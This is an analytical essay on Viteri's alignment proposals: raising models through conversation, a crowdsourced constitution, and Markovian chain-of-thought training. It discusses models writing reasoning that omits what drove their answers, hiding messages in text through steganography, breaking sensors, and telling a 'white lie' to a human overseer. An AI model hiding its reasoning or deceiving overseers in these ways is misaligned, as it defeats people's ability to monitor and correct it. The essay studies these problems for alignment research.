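Viteri conceded this for ordinary language models and said that he had meant the loop, which keeps actions apart from observations. This answers the example, since the loss in the loop no longer pushes the model's actions to match a data set. But it doesn't produce the effect he predicted, because the loss scores only the model's forecast of the Observation, not the Action that led to it. A model might keep habits that lead to predictable replies for longer, because its weights change more slowly when replies are predictable, but this effect would probably be weak. A direct reward for predictable observations would strengthen it but would also give the model an incentive to break its sensors. Viteri called his claim an empirical prediction that might be wrong, and said that the method didn't depend on it. I think he is right that it doesn't, because a model can learn from its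 parents' answers without seeking out predictable ones.

In a variant he calls the kindergarten phase, the messages come from other language models, each also learning to predict text from the internet. When their texts overlap, one model may have information that would lower another's loss. Viteri expects this to favour honest and efficient communicators, because the others would stop talking to a model that wasted their time. But the models would have to learn from experience which others to talk to, and the loop does not grade that choice either.

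### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes mainly objected that the essay never specified the AI. He asked Viteri to imagine a program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years. The program will learn only chess, however loving the family is. Viteri replied that such a program is less of an AI than GPT-4, which can adapt to many environments. Byrnes thought this reply was circular because it builds human-like traits into the definition of AI.

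Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange. A system can benefit from a childhood only if it is built to learn from one, and someone has to build it. Viteri came close to accepting this in an addendum, writing that the programmer must shape the loop through which the AI deals with its environment, but that this shaping can be "quite light-handed". His reply about bodies was more successful. When Byrnes said that language models lack them, Viteri answered that bodies seemed irrelevant, and Byrnes agreed to set the point aside by imagining a quadriplegic child. Viteri then added that GPT-4 has many human concepts without having controlled a body.

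Hunger is a harder example for Viteri. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a model trained to predict what people say will say it when other people would be hungry. Byrnes expected the model to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what it sees and hears. Viteri pointed to the loop and the kindergarten. The loop partly answers this, since a model would learn to use a low-battery signal if the conversation regularly stopped soon afterwards. It could then predict the interruption but would have no reason to mind it. Byrnes thinks animals eat because their brains reward eating when they are hungry. Viteri suggested that decision transformers, which learn to predict the actions that go with a given level of reward, might bring rewards into his framework, but said he could be wrong.

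Byrnes then brought up Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed without a language to copy. He asked whether language models could do the same if they started from random weights and never saw any human language. Viteri first talked about how many examples people and models need, but Byrnes pointed out that these children had none. Viteri eventually said he would train the models on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, and then let them exchange messages. He suspected that they would invent a language.

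This is possible in principle. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) discusses research in which artificial agents developed their own signalling systems. But a signalling system is much simpler than a language with grammar, and such experiments often reward agents for communicating successfully, which Viteri's loop does not do.

Viteri narrowed his thesis after an exchange with Byrnes about sociopathy. Viteri had said that better communication makes a model more prosocial, and Byrnes answered that he had known high-functioning sociopaths who communicated more than most people. Viteri replied that selection removes sociopathy only to the extent that sociopathy reduces communication, for instance through lies or violence. Byrnes then suggested that if a sociopath's brain were copied into an AI and raised in a loving family, it would still grow up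 to be a sociopath. Viteri agreed and changed his claim to say that there is some level of competence, $\alpha$, above which nurture matters more than nature. He added that "matters more" would also need a precise definition.

Byrnes doubted that competence was the right dividing line, since cruel people can be extremely competent. He also cited twin and adoption studies, which he reads as showing that ordinary differences in parenting have little effect on personality. Those studies compare humans raised in fairly similar homes, so they are weak evidence about language models, whose training data can differ far more. Viteri's revised claim gives no value for $\alpha$, so any competent sociopath can be explained by setting it higher. And if an AI can become dangerous before it becomes wise, as Viteri believes, the AIs that matter most may well be below $\alpha$.

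Byrnes has since worked on what he thinks upbringing can't supply. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he asks what reward function and training setup researchers should use if they discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence.

### The crowdsourced constitution

In the same discussion, Viteri criticised Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, as heavy-handed because it tries to "hard-code what specifically is right and wrong". Yet he proposed a way to create a constitution himself in *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, his first response to an OpenAI call for proposals on steering AI democratically. Each voter writes a constitution. A GPT model then picks two of them, simulates a debate between the voters who wrote them, and merges them into one that both voters would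 accept. It repeats this until one constitution is left.

His sample run used five groups instead of individual voters: millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. The model merged the first four and stopped before reaching the environmentalists. Viteri admitted that the model did little more than combine everyone's ideas, and hoped that more rounds would help. In a later grant application, he combined his plan with one by Zachary Robertson, partly to deal with simulated debates that fail to represent people's real arguments.

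Commenters had the same worry. One quoted a paper that rejects replacing human participants with simulations on Polis, an online platform for public deliberation. Viteri agreed and offered to let voters rewrite any debate or merger. Voters could also write a paragraph as their vote, and a program would divide each vote among all the constitutions, giving the most weight to the one closest to the paragraph.

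Viteri's plan for a crowdsourced constitution would take its principles from many people, but it would still write down right and wrong for the model, which is what he objected to. Anthropic has tried a similar approach. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution, which the company then used to train a model.

### Experiments on nurture and communication

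Viteri's posts on conversationism report no training runs. The proposal closest to his, *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), is also untested. It would rewrite a model's training text as the experiences of a single "I", who learns from teachers and relatives in scripted dialogues and moves from simple subjects to hard ones. An existing model would do the rewriting, much like the GPT-Nanny. The paper doesn't call for live conversation from the start, because a model needs basic language first.

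The best evidence that upbringing matters comes from an experiment that involved no conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between a safe action and a harmful one. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents in which AIs behaved well, which made up about 1% of the text, cut this to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after further safety training, with rates of 34% and 9% when the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

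This supports Viteri's view that training data shapes a model's dispositions, at least as measured by multiple-choice answers. It doesn't show whether nurture matters more than nature, because every model had the same architecture. Removing most of the text about AI lowered the harmful choices only to 31%, so giving the model good examples helped more than keeping it away from bad ones.

Training on conversation has worked less well in small models. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of talk between children and their caregivers. It picked the child's real reply over a random one 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on more varied text. But on a standard grammar test, where guessing scores 50%, it scored 56% and the other model scored 72%. Further training on pairs of real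 and random replies raised the dialogue score to 68%, while training with each of four rewards for good communication lowered it slightly.

Live conversation with a teacher seems to require a learner that already knows a good deal. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), a small model talks with a much larger one over several turns and learns to prefer replies closer to the teacher's. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble keeping the dialogue going, and the gains from reward training were inconsistent. So it may be necessary in practice to start with a GPT-J already pretrained on a large amount of text.

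The kind of feedback matters too. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small models on speech to children, then rewarded them for sentences likely to draw particular responses from a caregiver. With a million words of initial training, rewarding sentences whose structure a caregiver would reuse raised the share of the models' own sentences that were grammatical by about 8 percentage points. Rewarding sentences that would get a warm response lowered it by about 4 points. None of the rewards reliably improved the models' scores on standard grammar tests. Warmth may still matter for character, which is Viteri's concern, but the experiment didn't measure character.

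Stöpler and colleagues came closest to testing his idea that one agent should learn by informing another. One model summarised a passage, a second answered a question from the summary alone, and the first earned a reward when the answer was right. The researchers trained only the first model, because when both learn together, their words tend to drift from their ordinary meanings. The summaries changed, but the first model's grammar didn't improve, and a penalty for length made it drop small words, as in a telegram.

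All the models in Viteri's kindergarten learn at the same time, so it runs this risk. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* suggests that something similar may already affect coding agents, which use invented jargon and assume that readers have seen everything the agents have. One possible cause it gives is that these agents train by communicating with other models and not with people. This is a guess based on one user's coding sessions, but a kindergarten would need regular human visitors to guard against the problem.

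## Markovian training: making a model answer from its written reasoning alone

Viteri's plans for conversation remained untested, but he ran experiments on a narrower kind of communication, in which a language model writes notes about a question and the answer then has to come from the notes alone. He worked on this with Max Lamparth, Peter Chatain and his supervisor Clark Barrett, and they posted the first version of their paper in April 2024.

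Language models usually do better on hard questions if they first write out some reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought* (CoT). Viteri and colleagues cite two results as evidence that this text may not explain the model's answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, nudged models toward an answer with irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The models wrote reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the nudge. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning and found that some models gave the same answer anyway. Such a model may be working out the answer directly from the question, which is still in its input, rather than from the written reasoning.

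### From truthful to informative

The title of the first version referred to "truthful" language modelling, and later versions changed the word to "informative". An appendix explains that anyone can measure how informative a model is from its inputs and outputs alone, while its truthfulness depends on its beliefs, which are hidden inside it.

The first version defined a sender as informative to a receiver to the extent that its messages help the receiver predict what it will observe next. The receiver could be a person, but in the training runs it was a copy of the model that wrote the message. The new term is weaker than the old one because a message can lead a reader to the right prediction for the wrong reasons.

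### Removing the question

In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. The model reads a question and a fixed instruction, which in one version was "Produce minimal text which will help you answer the question."
2. It writes a CoT of limited length.
3. The program removes the question.
4. A model that sees only the CoT gives a probability to each token of the correct answer.

Mathematicians call a process Markovian if its future depends on its past only through its present state. Viteri and colleagues call their model a *Markovian language model* because the CoT serves as its state. Their definition also covers longer sequences, such as a document cut into pieces. An update function $u$ produces a new state from the old state and the latest piece, and a prediction function $\pi$ gives probabilities for the next piece from the state alone. This resembles the State, Action and Observation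 loop in Viteri's essays on conversation, but has no actions.

The reward compares the trained model's text $c$ with a text $c'$ that the original, untrained model wrote for the same question. If $a$ is the correct answer, then

$$R = \ln \pi(a \mid c) - \ln \pi(a \mid c')$$

The average of this reward is the *informativeness* of the trained model relative to the baseline. If the correct answer has probability 0.8 given the trained CoT and 0.2 given the baseline CoT, the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Without the baseline, a model would earn high rewards on questions with easily guessed answers, no matter what it wrote.

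### Learning from sampled text

Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. That doesn't work directly here, because the model samples its words one at a time, and a word can't change by a small amount. Viteri and colleagues considered passing the network's internal vectors forward instead of words, which would have solved the problem but made the reasoning unreadable.

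They use a *policy gradient* instead. The model writes a text, the program computes its reward, and training makes that text more likely in proportion to the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(c \mid q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model that writes the CoT, and $J$ is the average reward. Training requires no examples of good reasoning, since the model learns by trial and error which texts make the answer easier to predict.

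Markovian training was hard to get working. The first version asked the model to add fifteen numbers, and a CoT had to get all but the last few additions right before it earned any partial credit. A confident wrong total earned less than a random guess would have. Training tended to push the model away from ordinary language, in some runs until it repeated a single token. Viteri and colleagues spent about $9,000 on roughly 3,000 hours of computing, although the final run took only five hours on one chip. Keeping the model near its starting point helped most. They trained only a small set of added weights and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to move far from the original model. For example, once a good CoT is 1.2 times as likely as it was under the original weights, making it more likely earns no extra reward.

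The version that appeared at ICLR in 2026 uses a method modelled on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several CoTs and training compares them with one another. Suppose four CoTs for one question give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the baseline gives it 0.2. The rewards are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the first two CoTs more likely and the last two less likely. The third becomes less likely even though it matched the baseline, because its reward is below the group's average. If all four share one baseline, its value cancels out of these scores. A further penalty grows with the KL divergence between the trained model's writing and the pretrained model's.

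The published version also changes who reads the CoT. In the first version the reader was a frozen copy of the original model, because training the writer and the reader together had proved unstable. In the published version the same weights write the CoT and score the answer, so the reward itself depends on $\theta$, and the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta\big]$$

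The first term trains the model to write more useful text, and the second trains it to use that text better.

A reader that learns alongside the writer can adapt to the writer's habits, so the writer is no longer forced to use language that an unmodified model understands. To prevent this, Stöpler and colleagues trained only one of their two models and kept the reader frozen. The extra term also doesn't always help, since the model scored higher on the GSM8K test without it.

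### Results on arithmetic and exam questions

The early experiments used Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. After the model was trained on sums of fifteen numbers below 100, up to 90% of its CoTs contained the correct total. But the frozen reader gave the answer's tokens an average probability of only about 50%. Viteri and colleagues attribute this to formatting, since nobody had trained the reader to predict a number straight after "Answer:" and it therefore spread some of its probability over other tokens.

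A revised version added GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, on which Mistral's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 35.7%. The revised version's learning curves for addition look better than a typical run would, because results varied so much that the researchers plotted the best of four runs at each point.

In the published version, accuracy rises from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K and from 36.1% to 79.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. (ARC here stands for the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, not the Alignment Research Center.) Guessing among four options would score about 25% on ARC-Challenge, so the model started not far above chance on that test.

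Most of these gains come from reinforcement learning rather than the bottleneck, which slightly reduces accuracy. Viteri and colleagues also trained a non-Markovian variant in the same way but let it see the question when it answered. They report that the Markovian model comes within about 3 to 4 percentage points of this variant on average. The gap is larger on some tasks, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, where it is 13 points. Viteri and colleagues call the variant an "upper bound" in the abstract on the conference website. The abstract in the proceedings omits this phrase and is more accurate, because nothing guarantees that a model that can see the question will learn to use it better.

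### Damaging the reasoning

If a model's answer depends on its written chain of thought (CoT), damaging the CoT should make the correct answer less likely. To test this, Viteri and colleagues cut off the end of the CoT, replaced some of its digits with random ones, or swapped characters at random, then measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

Early in training on addition, this damage slightly helped, because the reader could not yet predict the answer and the text made its predictions worse. As training went on, the same amount of damage hurt more and more. In the published version, corrupting the CoT also lowers the log-probability of the answer more for Markovian models than for the non-Markovian variants.

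A model that sees only the CoT cannot use the question to repair a damaged step, so that comparison mostly confirms that the bottleneck works as designed. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) had raised a related problem in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which is that a model may ignore changes to its reasoning simply because it is good at the task. Viteri and colleagues think that removing the question reduces this problem, but they accept that a thorough answer would require shorter CoTs than they had managed.

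In the damage tests, cutting just the last 10% of the CoT began to hurt performance early in training. Viteri and colleagues infer that the model reading the CoT relies especially on its end, where the answer or the step just before it is likely to be.

### Whether the text explains the answer

The abstract of the published version compares the CoT to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder has to recover its whole input, but the reader of the CoT only has to recover the answer, and the shortest text that lets it do so perfectly is the answer itself.

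The limit on length doesn't prevent this. The sum of fifteen numbers below 100 takes at most 11 bits to specify. In the first version, the model wrote 400 tokens, while the question and answer were each at most 70 tokens. Even at one bit per token, 400 tokens could hold far more than the sum. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that this is "far from being a compression", but argue that Mistral can't add fifteen numbers without writing out the steps. That argument is reasonable for Mistral, but a model better at addition could compute the total without written steps and surround it with arbitrary ones.

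An example in the first version of the paper shows that reasoning with arithmetic mistakes can still earn a high reward. The trained model had to add 39, 54, 25, 7, 94, 39, 96, 75, 70, 44, 48, 52, 64, 94 and 18. Its running total was correct up to 499, but it then wrote 499 + 44 = 553, which is ten too high. Four steps later it added 84 instead of 94, which made the total ten lower. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the model reached the correct total of 819. The reader gave this answer a loss of 0.0008, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99.9%.

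The mistakes may have cancelled by luck, or the model may have had some sense of the total before it finished the steps and adjusted one of them to fit. We can't tell which from the text, and the reward is the same either way. The example also falls short of the researchers' own ideal of a *fragile* explanation, in which changing any step would change the result.

The bottleneck controls how the question can influence the answer, but it doesn't limit what happens before the model writes. Suppose a model favours option B because B was the correct answer to the last five questions. It can write a plausible argument for B, and a reader who sees only that argument will choose B. The text caused the answer and would pass every damage test, but it leaves out why the model chose B. The models that Turpin and colleagues studied did much the same.

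Newer models trained extensively to reason have this problem too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Markovian training would hide the hint at the answering step, so the hint could affect the answer only through the written reasoning. But the model would still see the hint while writing that reasoning, and could argue for the hinted answer without mentioning it.

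Viteri and colleagues seem aware of this limit, since from the revised version on they say that they aim for informativeness rather than *faithfulness* (whether the text reflects the process inside the model). The revised version describes the method as "ensuring the CoT is causally load-bearing", while their summary on the Hoover Institution's website makes the weaker claim that the reasoning is "more causally load-bearing rather than optional". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a reader can depend on the final total while ignoring most of the steps above it.

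### Private codes

A model could also satisfy the reward with text that people can't follow. Viteri and colleagues illustrate this by asking Claude 3 Opus to compress their paper's abstract and then expand it. The compressed version is a dense string with most of the vowels missing, and it isn't informative to a person. Claude still recovered nearly all of the content, although it expanded "MT", evidently short for Markovian training, into an invented method, "Motivate-Then-Predict".

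In the published version, they reply that the KL penalty and the natural tendencies of gradient descent discourage *steganography*. The penalty does apply to hidden messages. If the pretrained model finds "so" and "thus" equally likely, a writer that always picks "thus" to signal one thing and "so" to signal another incurs a penalty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for each hidden bit. Hiding 11 bits would add about 7.6. Whether a model would still hide them depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted and how much the hidden bits raise the reward. For most questions, stating the answer openly probably incurs a smaller penalty, so the argument is stronger against secret codes than against texts that just give the answer.

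The other evidence against private codes comes from giving the CoTs to different models. In the early experiments, Llama 2, which had no part in the training, also became better at predicting the answer from Mistral's text. In the first version, Llama 2's improvement stopped after about 200 training steps while Mistral's continued, which Viteri and colleagues took as a possible sign that the model writing the CoTs was adapting to the particular model reading them. The published version also finds that CoTs work for models of other designs. These results make it unlikely that the CoTs are in a code only one model can read. They don't establish that people can follow the text, since language models learn from similar data and may share an ability to read shorthand. A CoT that simply stated the answer would also work for other models.

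Viteri and colleagues suggest using a less capable reader, using several different readers, or prompting the reader to imitate the intended audience. People could also serve as readers, but they would be too slow and expensive for most training.

### Back to the diamond

An appendix to the paper discusses eliciting latent knowledge, using the same example of a guarded diamond. Viteri and colleagues write there that their approach "favors the second generalization behavior", meaning the human simulator that the Alignment Research Center wanted to avoid.

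In the proposed method, the AI would send messages to a person and be rewarded according to how well she then predicts the next frames from the camera. It would get no reward for telling her what she already believes, but it would get one for warning her about tampering that showed up in later frames. Training could continue even after the AI became better than her at predicting the frames, because the correct answers come from the camera rather than from a human.

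But the camera can't provide the answer if a thief has tampered with it so well that every later frame looks normal. The model would then get no reward for warning the person, and if knowing the truth made the person's predictions worse, the model would get more reward for telling the "white lie" from Viteri's contest entry.

In the paper's impact statement, Viteri and colleagues go further and suggest that better foresight may produce better values. They define values as opinions about how to act so that "the collective system can attain better foresight". Defining values this way assumes much of the conclusion, and it fits awkwardly with Viteri's earlier doubts about equating human values with prediction.
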